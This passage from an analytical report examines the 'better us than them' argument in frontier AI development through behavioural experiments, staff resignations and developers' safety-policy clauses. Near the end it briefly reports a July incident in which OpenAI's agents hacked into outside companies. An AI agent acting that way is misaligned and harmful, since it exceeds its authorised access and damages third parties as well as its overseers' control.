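Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Meta are ordinary corporations whose founders have long held most of the votes through special shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, traces part of Anthropic's new structure to the same model. The formal duties of Alphabet's and Meta's directors most resemble those of the Panalba boards that received no special instructions, but a few founders can overrule the other shareholders, so the result depends more on what those founders want. The group experiments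 therefore provide little evidence about a company in which one or two people have the final say.

### Does being watched improve behaviour?

Levitt and List expected close scrutiny to make people behave better, and several experiments support them. Others found weak effects or none. In *Image Concerns and the Dynamics of Prosocial Behavior* (Hofmeier and Strang, 2023), students did dull tasks to earn money for a children's charity. In the first experiment, an observer monitored some students' screens, and those students then reported their results to the observer in person. They earned slightly more for the charity than students who worked unobserved, but the evidence for a difference was weak.

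The second experiment closely followed an earlier study by Ariely, Bracha and Meier, which found that people work harder for charity in public. Some students knew they would have to announce their donation to everyone in the room. They did not earn detectably more than the others, though with only 77 participants the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. In both experiments, everyone then made another donation decision in private, and those who had been watched earlier were not significantly more generous.

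An observer's ability to respond may matter more than their presence. Bolton, Dimant and Schmidt (2019), in *When a Nudge Backfires*, gave a decider and a charity €10 each. The decider could give money to the charity or take money from it. In one version, another participant saw the choice and could then reward the decider from a separate fund. Deciders gave more and took less than when nobody was watching. In another version, the observer could only watch, and behaviour did not improve overall and, if anything, got worse.

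In a larger online experiment, Bolton and colleagues confirmed that a passive observer could make people behave more selfishly. Their evidence suggests that being watched made deciders more averse to being worse off than others. Drawing attention to what other people did in the same situation prevented this effect and made deciders more generous. A developer's audience might therefore achieve more by pointing to a company that has shown restraint than by only watching.

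Some observers of frontier developers can reward or punish them, and others cannot. A newspaper reader can do little, but employees can resign, customers can leave and governments can withhold contracts. However, the most influential observers do not always want restraint. An investor may profit from an early release, whereas the observer who could reward people in the experiment had nothing to gain if they took the charity's money.

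### Changing the decision or changing the explanation

Someone who expects criticism can behave better or prepare a better defence. Let G be an executive's gain from a risky release, and L the loss from public blame if the harm comes to light and nobody accepts an excuse. Let v be the probability that the public blames the company for a visible harm, and a the share of that blame that a good explanation removes. An executive who cares only about gain and blame goes ahead if

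G > v × (1 − a) × L.

More scrutiny raises v. If v rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and the executive has no defence, the expected loss doubles from 0.3L to 0.6L, which may be enough to stop the release. But scrutiny also gives the executive more reason to prepare a defence. If "a rival would have done it anyway" removes half the blame, the expected loss falls back to 0.3L. The executive then makes the same decision as before, and the public hears the replacement argument more often.

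Delegation removed more than half of the punishment in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, so a could plausibly be 0.5. We don't know whether the replacement argument works as well on the public. It might even backfire, because a developer that calls a release dangerous but unavoidable admits it knew of the danger.

Having to justify a decision may also change how managers reach it without improving the decision. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of accountability among managers, describes "policy bolstering", in which managers who must justify themselves favour the decision-making method their constituency prefers. In an advertising agency, researchers may favour figures while creative staff favour personal judgement. Similarly, an AI executive who answers to investors and national security officials may learn to explain every choice in terms of competition, while one who answers to safety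 researchers may learn to explain the same choices as ways to reduce risk.

Public scrutiny gives developers one reason for restraint that the replacement argument does not remove. People can see the harm a company's product causes, but not the harm a rival would have caused in its place. Even if a rival were certain to release an equally dangerous model, a developer worried about its reputation would prefer the rival to be blamed for the disaster. It would therefore have a reason to hold back even though doing so would save no victims.

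Fear of blame should restrain executives most when investigators can trace an injury to a particular product, for example when a company weakens a safeguard and a user then harms someone. It should restrain them less during training, which the public cannot watch. It offers the least protection against the largest catastrophes, because it depends on people surviving to assign blame.

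## Do the people who lead AI companies differ from experimental subjects?

The leaders of frontier developers founded or joined their companies with the backing of investors and boards, rather than being assigned to their jobs at random. People who thought the work was wrong could stay away. This is self-selection, in which people with certain preferences choose, or are chosen for, a role. Someone who turns down a job in AI never has to decide whether to release a dangerous model, so a forecast based on people in general may be wrong for those who took the job.

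### How selection changes a forecast

In the mouse experiment, 46.0% of people accepted the money when alone and 58.6% did in groups. If everyone who would take it alone would also take it in a group, then 46.0% would take the money either way, 12.6% would take it only in a group, where someone else might take it too, and 41.4% would refuse it either way.

If the experiment were a job, and everyone who would never take the money turned it down, 46.0/58.6, or 78.5%, of the remaining people would take the money when deciding alone, and all of them would take it in a group. The effect of the group would grow from 12.6 to 21.5 percentage points. But if two-thirds of the people who take the money only in a group also turned the job down, 91.6% of the rest would take the money even when alone, and the effect would shrink to 8.4 points. Losing scrupulous people makes the remaining group behave worse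 on average, but it can make replaceability matter either more or less.

A company can also select for caution. If its interviews screened out half of the people who would always take the money, and nobody else, 29.9% of those remaining would take it when alone and 46.2% would take it when in a group.

The people who start AI companies are also self-selected for their beliefs. Suppose ten equally careful teams each estimate how much safer their AI company would be than its rivals. Some estimate too high and the others too low, and only the three most confident teams go ahead. Those three will probably have overestimated their own safety, which is a version of the winner's curse. Most founders who say "better us than them" could therefore be too optimistic, even if all of them are sincere.

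Ziegler and colleagues found little sign that selection mattered in their vaccine markets, but they assigned people to those markets, whereas AI staff choose their employers. Evidence from labour markets is therefore more relevant.

### Who takes work that others consider immoral?

If many people dislike immoral work, employers should have to pay more for it, and the people who accept it should be those who mind it least. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) tested both predictions.

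Schneider and colleagues began by asking 177 students to rate 20 industries from very moral to very immoral, and matched the ratings with 32,638 wage reports from Switzerland's labour force survey for 2010 to 2016. An industry one standard deviation higher in perceived immorality paid 14.8% more, after they allowed for differences such as workers' age, experience and managerial duties. They had picked those industries themselves, so they asked research assistants who did not know the hypothesis to pick another 50. The premium was then 7.4% using ratings from students, and 9.1% using ratings from a broadly representative sample of 303 Swiss residents.

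These industries may pay more for reasons that the survey did not record. The same problem would arise with AI companies, where high salaries could reflect scarce skills rather than compensation for doing something wrong.

Schneider and colleagues avoided this problem by running a laboratory labour market with 240 students in Zurich, in which they changed only the moral character of the job. They first measured the students' scruples by having each one report die rolls to another participant. Higher reports paid more, but a false one could mean that the other person lost money and UNICEF lost a malaria treatment for a child. They classed the 27.5% who lied for gain as less concerned with morality. Nearly all the others reported every roll honestly.

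The students then competed for work as advisers over 15 rounds, in markets of six workers and six computerised employers. An adviser recommended one of ten options to a client outside the laboratory. Nine options paid the client 1 Swiss franc and funded a malaria treatment, while the tenth paid the client nothing and took a treatment away. In the neutral job, advisers had to recommend one of the nine good options. In the immoral job, they had to recommend the harmful one and write that it would save the most children.

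The liars offered to do the immoral job 90.6% of the time and the honest students 61.6% of the time. Many of the honest students were unwilling to do it even for 50 francs a round, the most they could ask for. About a fifth of them never offered to do it, compared with 4.3% of the liars. In the neutral job, nearly everyone took part and employers hired the two groups equally often. The immoral job paid about 2.58 francs more per round on average, and the gap widened over the rounds even though the honest students could see how much the others were earning.

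Several days before the laboratory session, the students had said in a survey how willing they would be to work in 20 industries and at 26 well-known companies, including Philip Morris and UNICEF. Those who later lied about the die were more willing to work in industries and companies that other people rated as immoral. These were only stated preferences, but students whom employers hired more often for the immoral job in the laboratory had also expressed more interest in such industries.

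### A job that someone will do anyway

An honest student who refused the immoral advice job might have prevented some harm, because employers sometimes failed to fill it. On average they filled fewer than four of the six jobs per round, compared with nearly six in the neutral markets. Students might therefore have refused to protect the clients and the children, not because they objected to the job itself.

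The second experiment, with 354 participants, separated these motives by making refusal useless. Every market filled exactly four jobs in each round, and if too few people were willing, computerised workers filled the remaining jobs. The participants knew this. In terms of the replacement argument, r was 1.

This time the immoral job concerned guns. The worker had to choose a false statement that played down gun deaths among American children, and the researchers later showed the statement to people in the United States. The worker also took 0.60 francs from a donation to Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns against gun violence, and gave it to the National Rifle Association, which opposes gun controls. A worker could pay 0.20 francs to move only 0.40 francs, but a computerised worker never did.

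This is close to a laboratory version of "better us than them". Counting only the money taken from Everytown, a worker who paid to limit the transfer had an H_own of 0.40, while a computerised replacement had an H_rival of 0.60. Taking the job therefore changed the harm by

0.40 − 1 × 0.60 = −0.20 francs.

If the replacement was another participant who would also have paid, accepting the job made no difference. Either way, a careful worker could not make things worse by accepting, so someone who cared only about results had no reason to avoid the job and some reason to seek it.

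The honest participants still offered to do the gun job less often than the liars did (79.4% of the time, compared with 96.8%), and they asked for higher wages when they offered. Employers hired them 21.5 percentage points less often. In a version where the job moved money from the gun lobby to Everytown, the two groups behaved alike, which suggests that the honest participants objected to the gun job and not to competing for work in general.

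Their refusals were also expensive. In the last five rounds, the gun job paid 0.95 francs on average, while the harmless alternative paid 0.50. Someone could have taken the gun job, paid 0.20 to reduce the harm, and still come out 0.25 francs ahead. One participant objected so strongly that they left the session and gave up substantial earnings, despite knowing that leaving would not change the donations. The researchers had an assistant take the empty seat and keep refusing.

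Schneider and colleagues conclude that people avoid immoral work mainly because they don't want to be personally involved, and much less to prevent harm. Some workers in the experiment may also have wanted to avoid embarrassment, since each worker's photograph appeared on the screen beside their employment record.

This counts against the idea that the replacement argument persuades everyone, but the honest participants still offered to do the job four times out of five. They had been less willing in the first experiment, where refusing could do some good. We would expect this difference if the argument persuaded some of them. But the comparison can't settle the matter, because the experiments also differed in many other ways, including the job, the victims and the pay for not doing it.

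### Do people in harmful jobs reduce the harm?

Schneider and colleagues expected people who took the immoral job to rarely pay to make it less harmful, because the most scrupulous people would have avoided it. But hired workers paid to reduce the harm about 34% of the time. In the version that helped Everytown, workers could pay the same amount to increase the benefit by the same amount, but did so only about 17% of the time.

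Higher pay may explain some of the difference. When the researchers compared markets with similar wages, the difference fell from 17.2 to 9.9 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. Workers in the immoral job may also have been trying to ease their consciences, while those in the good job may have felt they had already done enough. The researchers thought of these explanations afterwards and did not design the experiment to test them.

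The result gives some support to people who say they can do good inside a harmful industry, though the workers did only modest good. If they reduced the transfer from 0.60 to 0.40 francs in 34% of cases, the average was 0.60 − 0.34 × 0.20 ≈ 0.53 francs, about 11% less than a computerised worker would have moved. In the harm model, a company that is only 11% less harmful than its rival lowers expected harm only if r is above 0.89. The workers met this condition because r was 1 in the experiment, but a developer cannot be sure that it would.

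Who took the job also mattered. Across the harmful and beneficial versions, when participants had the chance to pay for the better outcome, honest ones did so 40% of the time and liars 16%. So an industry that scrupulous people avoid loses many of those most likely to make it safer. This is the study's best argument for "better us than them", but liars can also make that claim, and it has to be true of the person making it.

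Paying 0.20 francs is also much easier than what a frontier developer may have to do. The worker kept the job and most of the wage, and faced no competitor who could use the concession to take over the market.

Whether AI companies attract or repel scrupulous people depends on how those people see the work. In Schneider and colleagues' model, a job puts off moral people only to the extent that they consider it immoral. People who think building frontier AI is reckless will stay away, but those who think a careful developer makes the world safer may apply for that reason. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes joining Anthropic in October 2024 largely because of such a belief, and thinks the company selects for altruistic employees and leaders.

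A good reputation may not be enough to attract scrupulous people. In the gun experiment, employers hired honest participants for the beneficial job no more often than they hired liars. But earlier research that Schneider and colleagues review finds that public service and other work with a social mission attract people who want to help others. On this evidence, a reputation for safety should at least keep scrupulous people from avoiding a developer, but it is less certain to attract more of them.

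### Do founders tolerate more risk?

A person can have strong scruples and still be unusually willing to take risks. People often assume that founders are more willing than most to take risks, since starting a company usually means giving up a safer job.

The evidence on entrepreneurs in general is more complicated. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship* (Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag, 2016) compared 2,288 Dutch entrepreneurs, managers and employees. The entrepreneurs described themselves as more willing to take risks than the managers and employees did. But when all three groups made choices that could earn them money, loss aversion was the only trait measured, among it, attitude to risk and dislike of unknown odds, that set the entrepreneurs apart from both other groups. They had less of this tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain.

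For example, suppose a person could lose €100 on a coin toss. Someone who gives losses twice the weight of gains will play only if the prize is at least €200, while someone who gives them one and a half times the weight will play for €150. The second person accepts more bets that can end in a loss, although the two may make the same choices when no loss is possible.

The implications for AI are unclear. A founder who minds losses less might be more willing to risk the company on an untested model. But the same founder should also be less afraid of losing a lead, and so might find it easier to pause. The study also measured how people treat risks to their own money, and a founder may be more or less careful with other people's lives.

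No study seems to have measured the risk or moral preferences of the people who founded or run frontier AI companies. There are so few of them that even if we surveyed them all, we would learn little about the people who might replace them. Most entrepreneurs also run businesses that could not harm the whole world. We therefore cannot infer from the Dutch results whether Dario Amodei or Sam Altman is more tolerant of risk than a typical laboratory subject.

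### An AI race with online participants

If the people who lead AI companies are in a race, their position in it may matter more than their taste for risk. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* with 338 people recruited online. Each played a company developing a technology in competition with one other participant.

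In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each round also paid the player some points, which depended on both choices:

| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it averaged nine rounds. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

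Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, one player always chooses Unsafe, and the rival always chooses Safe. The Unsafe player wins by 13.5 steps to 9 and has 9 × 2.4 + 100 = 121.6 points before any setback. If the maximum risk is 60%, the expected payoff is

0.4 × 121.6 ≈ 48.6 points.

If this player had also always chosen Safe, the players would have tied, with no risk of a setback. Each would have earned 9 × 1 + 50 = 59 points. The next table gives the expected payoffs for the other cases, calculated the same way.

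| Player's strategy | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59.0 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe, maximum risk 10% | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| Always Unsafe, maximum risk 60% | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| Always Unsafe, maximum risk 90% | 12.2 | 6.8 |

Against a safe rival, constant Unsafe play is worthwhile only when the maximum risk is 10%. Against an unsafe rival, it earns more than constant Safe play even when the risk is 90%, because the player who falls behind gets almost nothing. At that level of risk, a player can do better still by starting with Safe and then copying the unsafe rival. This player finishes half a step behind, earns 0.6 + 8 × 2 = 16.6 points, and avoids any setback, because only players who win or tie can suffer one.

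Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%. Their choices in a separate gambling task, a standard measure of risk preferences, also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if the rival had just done so. For a player who had chosen Safe in the previous round and was level with the rival, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8. That would raise a 60% chance of choosing Unsafe, for example, to about 73%.

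The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this association was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, those further ahead were estimated to choose Unsafe slightly more often.

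Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations. Each player's choices depended on the whole history of the race, and the rival's moves were not randomised. A player who expected a dangerous race from the start might have provoked the rival by playing Unsafe and then kept playing it. The vaccine market experiment gives better evidence that expectations about other people affect behaviour, because it randomly varied traders' information about their rivals.

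The risk result shows only that one short gambling task did not predict behaviour in one game. A chief executive's attitude to risk could still affect decisions the company makes over several years. If the result did carry over to companies, replacing a bold chief executive with a cautious one might change less than slowing down the company's closest rival.

The experiment also does not test the replacement excuse. Every participant had a rival, so there is no comparison group of people who decided alone. Only the players themselves were at risk, so someone who chose Unsafe did no harm to a charity, a mouse or a member of the public, and had nothing to excuse. Players who matched an unsafe rival were acting on the fear of losing the race.

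### People who left in 2026

Some AI staff have had to decide whether being replaceable is a reason to stay. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Antonin (2026) writes in *Good people refuse to do bad things*, a blog post on the responsibility of engineers, that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they would have vested.

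Some people who stayed shared Coxon's view of the danger. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (making AI systems behave as people intend) at Anthropic. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that people had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time important staff who remained at the company publicly agreed. People who agree about the size of the risk can still disagree about whether leaving reduces it.

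Joe Benton published *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* about two weeks after leaving the team (Benton, 2026). He describes former colleagues who feel trapped because they may take part in enormous harm if they continue, but less conscientious people will take their place if they stop. This is the developers' "better us than them" reasoning applied to a single employee. Benton chose to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI systems, because he thinks the public cannot restrain companies whose work it cannot see.

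Shaya Zarkesh, who led an internal research infrastructure team at Anthropic before leaving, thinks a company's belief that it is better than its competitors can sustain itself. Anthropic justifies pushing AI forward partly by saying it does not trust others to lead. In Zarkesh's view, this gives the company a reason to keep thinking badly of its competitors, since thinking better of them would make its own speed harder to defend. Individual employees have the same incentive, because people who want to help the world find it painful to consider that their work may be harming it.

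Selection would strengthen this tendency. People who lose faith in the company are more likely to leave, and those who remain then hear less disagreement. Zarkesh writes that he did not see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left. Former employees are not neutral either, because they have a motive to believe that they were right to leave. Coxon's account is a little more credible because he forfeited money to give it, but that shows only that he is sincere, and he could still be wrong.

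### Should safety-minded staff leave?

On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, asked employees who prioritize safety to leave frontier AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the companies' aim of releasing the next model. He also rejects two forms of the replacement argument. One is that the United States must build self-improving AI before China does. The other is that each American company must get there before the others because only it would use the technology morally, which cannot be true of every company.

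Bengio says he once fell into motivated reasoning himself, believing what he needed to believe to carry on with work he loved. He now runs LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he invites people who leave the companies to join efforts like it. This gives him an interest in their leaving, but he is also offering them useful work.

How much good leaving does depends on the person's job. Suppose a company replaces a departing employee with an equally effective one with probability r. On average, leaving prevents (1 − r) × H if the employee was making models more powerful and contributed harm H, and loses (1 − r) × B if the employee was making models safer and contributed benefit B. With r = 0.9, each departure removes only a tenth of the employee's contribution. An employee who is likely to be replaced therefore has less reason to leave a job that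 makes AI more dangerous, and less reason to stay in a safety job.

Benton's colleagues describe a fear that their successors would be less conscientious. If a safety researcher does 10 units of good, and the company is certain to replace them (r = 1) with someone who does 4, then 6 units are lost when the researcher leaves. Bengio's advice is then sound only if the researcher can do more than 6 units of good elsewhere, or if leaving does some good in itself.

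Leaving can do good by drawing attention to a danger. Antonin reports that Coxon's announcement received more than 115 million views. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public concern in the following days. Calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies increased that concern further. Few resignations will have that effect, and later ones may attract less notice because they are no longer surprising.

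Departures also make dangerous work more expensive. In the gun experiment, refusals did not prevent any job from being done, but they raised the pay for the harmful job well above that for the beneficial one. If many researchers refused to join a frontier developer, it would have to pay the remaining ones more. But the extra money would go to the people with the fewest objections, which is one reason to doubt that higher wages alone would make the company behave better.

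There are also good reasons to stay. Even Bengio accepts that employees have far more information and resources than the public. Zarkesh, who is no longer convinced that the world is better off with Anthropic, still gives it a lot of credit for publishing safety research, letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and moving many researchers from making models more capable to making them safer. Employees can put pressure on their companies without leaving, as those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did. And if a careful company lost its best people, rivals who are less worried about the risks might benefit.

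Someone who stays for these reasons also has to watch their own incentives. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied the risks of AI for years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he would help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He wrote that he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave, or see his Anthropic shares lose value, but that some risk of distorted incentives remained. A reader asked why he was taking shares at all when his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe.

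If many careful people left an AI company, the average behaviour of its staff could get worse without anyone changing their mind. At the gun experiment's rates of 40% for honest participants and 16% for liars, a team with equal numbers of each would pay for the better outcome 28% of the time. If half of the honest members left and nobody replaced them, the rate would fall to 24%. Public pressure from the people who left could easily outweigh this small drop. The drop would be larger if the company depended on a few people willing to object and they were the ones who left.

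## What do developers' policies and statements show?

On May 25, 2015, about six months before he and others founded OpenAI, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He added that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email is public because it became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

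Altman was trying to interest a rich man in a project, so he had a reason to make it sound urgent. But he was already making the replacement argument before he had an AI company, investors or a lead to protect. He claimed that AI would come whatever he did (r close to 1) and that Google would handle it worse (H_rival above H_own). He gave no evidence for either claim in the email. Acting on them also gave Google a new competitor, which later developers could cite in making the same argument.

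### From OpenAI's founders to Hinton

OpenAI's founders soon used the "better us than them" argument against one another. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, writing to Elon Musk for himself and Greg Brockman, noted Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create a dictatorship with artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most tasks. Sutskever wrote that, for the same reason, it would be a bad idea to set up OpenAI so that Musk could become a dictator.

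In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Someone who sincerely believed the "better us than them" argument should be willing to make this promise. But the charter let OpenAI judge which rivals qualified, and a company that wanted to win could always decide that a rival's values fell short.

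In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter that called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful AI models. When he presented his own AI company, xAI, that July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so xAI would build it.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's models, told the New York Times in May 2023, after leaving Google, that he consoled himself about his part with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." By Christensen's standard for arms sellers, a justification offered decades later counts for little, and Hinton seems to have agreed, since he called it an excuse. It is also less convincing for him than for most people, because he kept working on neural networks through years when few others thought them promising, and someone else might have taken a long time to do the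 same work.

### What Anthropic promised, and what it removed

Remarks like these are not binding. Written safety policies come closer to being binding, and Anthropic's has changed the most. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy of September 2023 as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. The policy used if-then rules. If a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to put stricter safeguards in place before going further. If Anthropic could not build them in time, it had to stop.

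Even then, the promise had an exception for rivals, which grew with each major version. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Under the second version, in October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then also press the US government to act.

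Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause, so it no longer needed an exception. It kept Anthropic's existing safeguards, but some stronger ones for future models, such as security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

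Anthropic justifies the change with the "better us than them" form of the replacement argument. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic writes that this "could" make the world less safe. The policy does not estimate how likely a rival is to take Anthropic's place, or how soon. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it changed its policy because of what it expected rivals to do.

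In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives other reasons, less related to competition. Its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The US government had also turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards might be impossible for any company to build alone. A RAND report described the highest level of security, against the most capable states, as "currently not possible".

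The last of these justifies going ahead only when combined with the claim about rivals. Under the original policy, a company that could not build the required safeguards had to stop, even if it had a good excuse.

### The appendix on competitors

Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times since February. Version 3.4 (2026), in effect since July 8, still contains an appendix that makes some of Anthropic's conduct depend on other developers. The strongest commitments apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whose work on AI research has roughly doubled the pace of progress.

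| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay as needed until it does |
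| Strong evidence that a competitor has a clearly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | No specific commitment to delay |

The last row, which isn't in the appendix, covers the case the other rows leave out. Developers usually have this case in mind when they say that a rival would carry on. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and the latest version says that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Both statements permit Anthropic to pause, which it was always free to do.

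The first row fits the harm model well. Anthropic promises to hold back when replacement is unlikely, which is when holding back prevents harm, and the promise lapses when a rival catches up. But the standard of evidence favours going ahead. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival will soon build an equally dangerous model. With r = 0.3, going ahead adds 70% of the harm to what would have happened otherwise. Yet the commitment might not apply, because Anthropic would hardly have "clear evidence" that no such rival will appear. This nearly reverses Christensen's presumption that an arms sale makes a difference, although the company says it will use its best judgement where the evidence is incomplete.

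Other parts of the policy make the argument harder to use casually. Anthropic must publish regular reports on the risks of its models. If it thinks the industry's overall risk is high, and partly justifies going ahead by citing the risk that others create anyway, the report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors'. It must also explain how the comparison affected the decision and what the company did to get governments to act. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide, but if this reasoning plays a "major role", the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Management still has some room to describe the role as minor.

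### Was the change honest or convenient?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, thinks that Anthropic broke its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. *responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned in a footnote that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. It concedes that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". If the company knew about that impression and benefited from it in hiring, the footnote is a weak defence.

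Williams and Freund viewed the change rather negatively at first but came to see it more positively. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think an open admission is better than a promise the company won't keep. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a very expensive delay. If it had invoked its exception instead, it would have had a reason to understate its own contribution to the risk.

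Williams and Freund worry most that other companies may now weaken their own safety promises and cite Anthropic, a risk the harm model also raises. Eleven other developers had adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first, and many modelled theirs on it. Each company that weakens its promises makes the next one's claim that "the others won't hold back" more accurate. A real pause might have had the opposite effect, because the sacrifice would have been evidence that Anthropic took the danger seriously. Williams and Freund think it could have prompted others to act.

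### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind write the same clause

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must then announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer.

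OpenAI uses the replacement argument more narrowly than Anthropic does, because the rival must already have acted. But a rival's release does not by itself make OpenAI's harmless, since the harms from the two can add up. Relaxing a safeguard adds no harm only if the people it lets through would have done the same damage with the rival's model. Suppose a weaker safeguard lets through dangerous requests from ten people, nine of whom would otherwise have got equally good help from the rival. Relaxing the safeguard then allows one more person to get dangerous help. If only two would have gone to the rival, it allows eight more. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out relaxing the safeguard in the second case, if the company can estimate how many users would switch.

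The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are vaguer. They present some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because these would benefit society much less if only one company adopted them, and say that Google's own adoption may depend on whether other companies follow. They don't specify how many others would have to do so, or how Google would show that they hadn't. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy moved towards this position, but with more detail about what would change the company's mind.

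All three companies have put the argument into formal policy, some more strongly than others. OpenAI's clause is the easiest for outsiders to check because it depends on a rival's public release. A claim that a rival will "soon" have a dangerous model is harder to check because it depends on information that only the rival has.

### The calls for a joint slowdown

If developers race only because others do, they should welcome an agreement that slows everyone. In 2026, many of them asked for one. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July wanted the US government to help create a way for developers to slow down together. Amodei followed in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

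Amodei's reasons for changing his mind had little to do with rivals. He wrote that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into outside companies. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. That is a claim about what a delay would achieve, and whether it is right doesn't depend on Anthropic having competitors.

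He again considered competition when he discussed what Anthropic would do. He proposed three steps: giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own, which would make a slowdown easier to verify but would not slow development. He argued that a coordinated approach would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and noted that some kinds of agreement between companies are legally difficult without the government's support.

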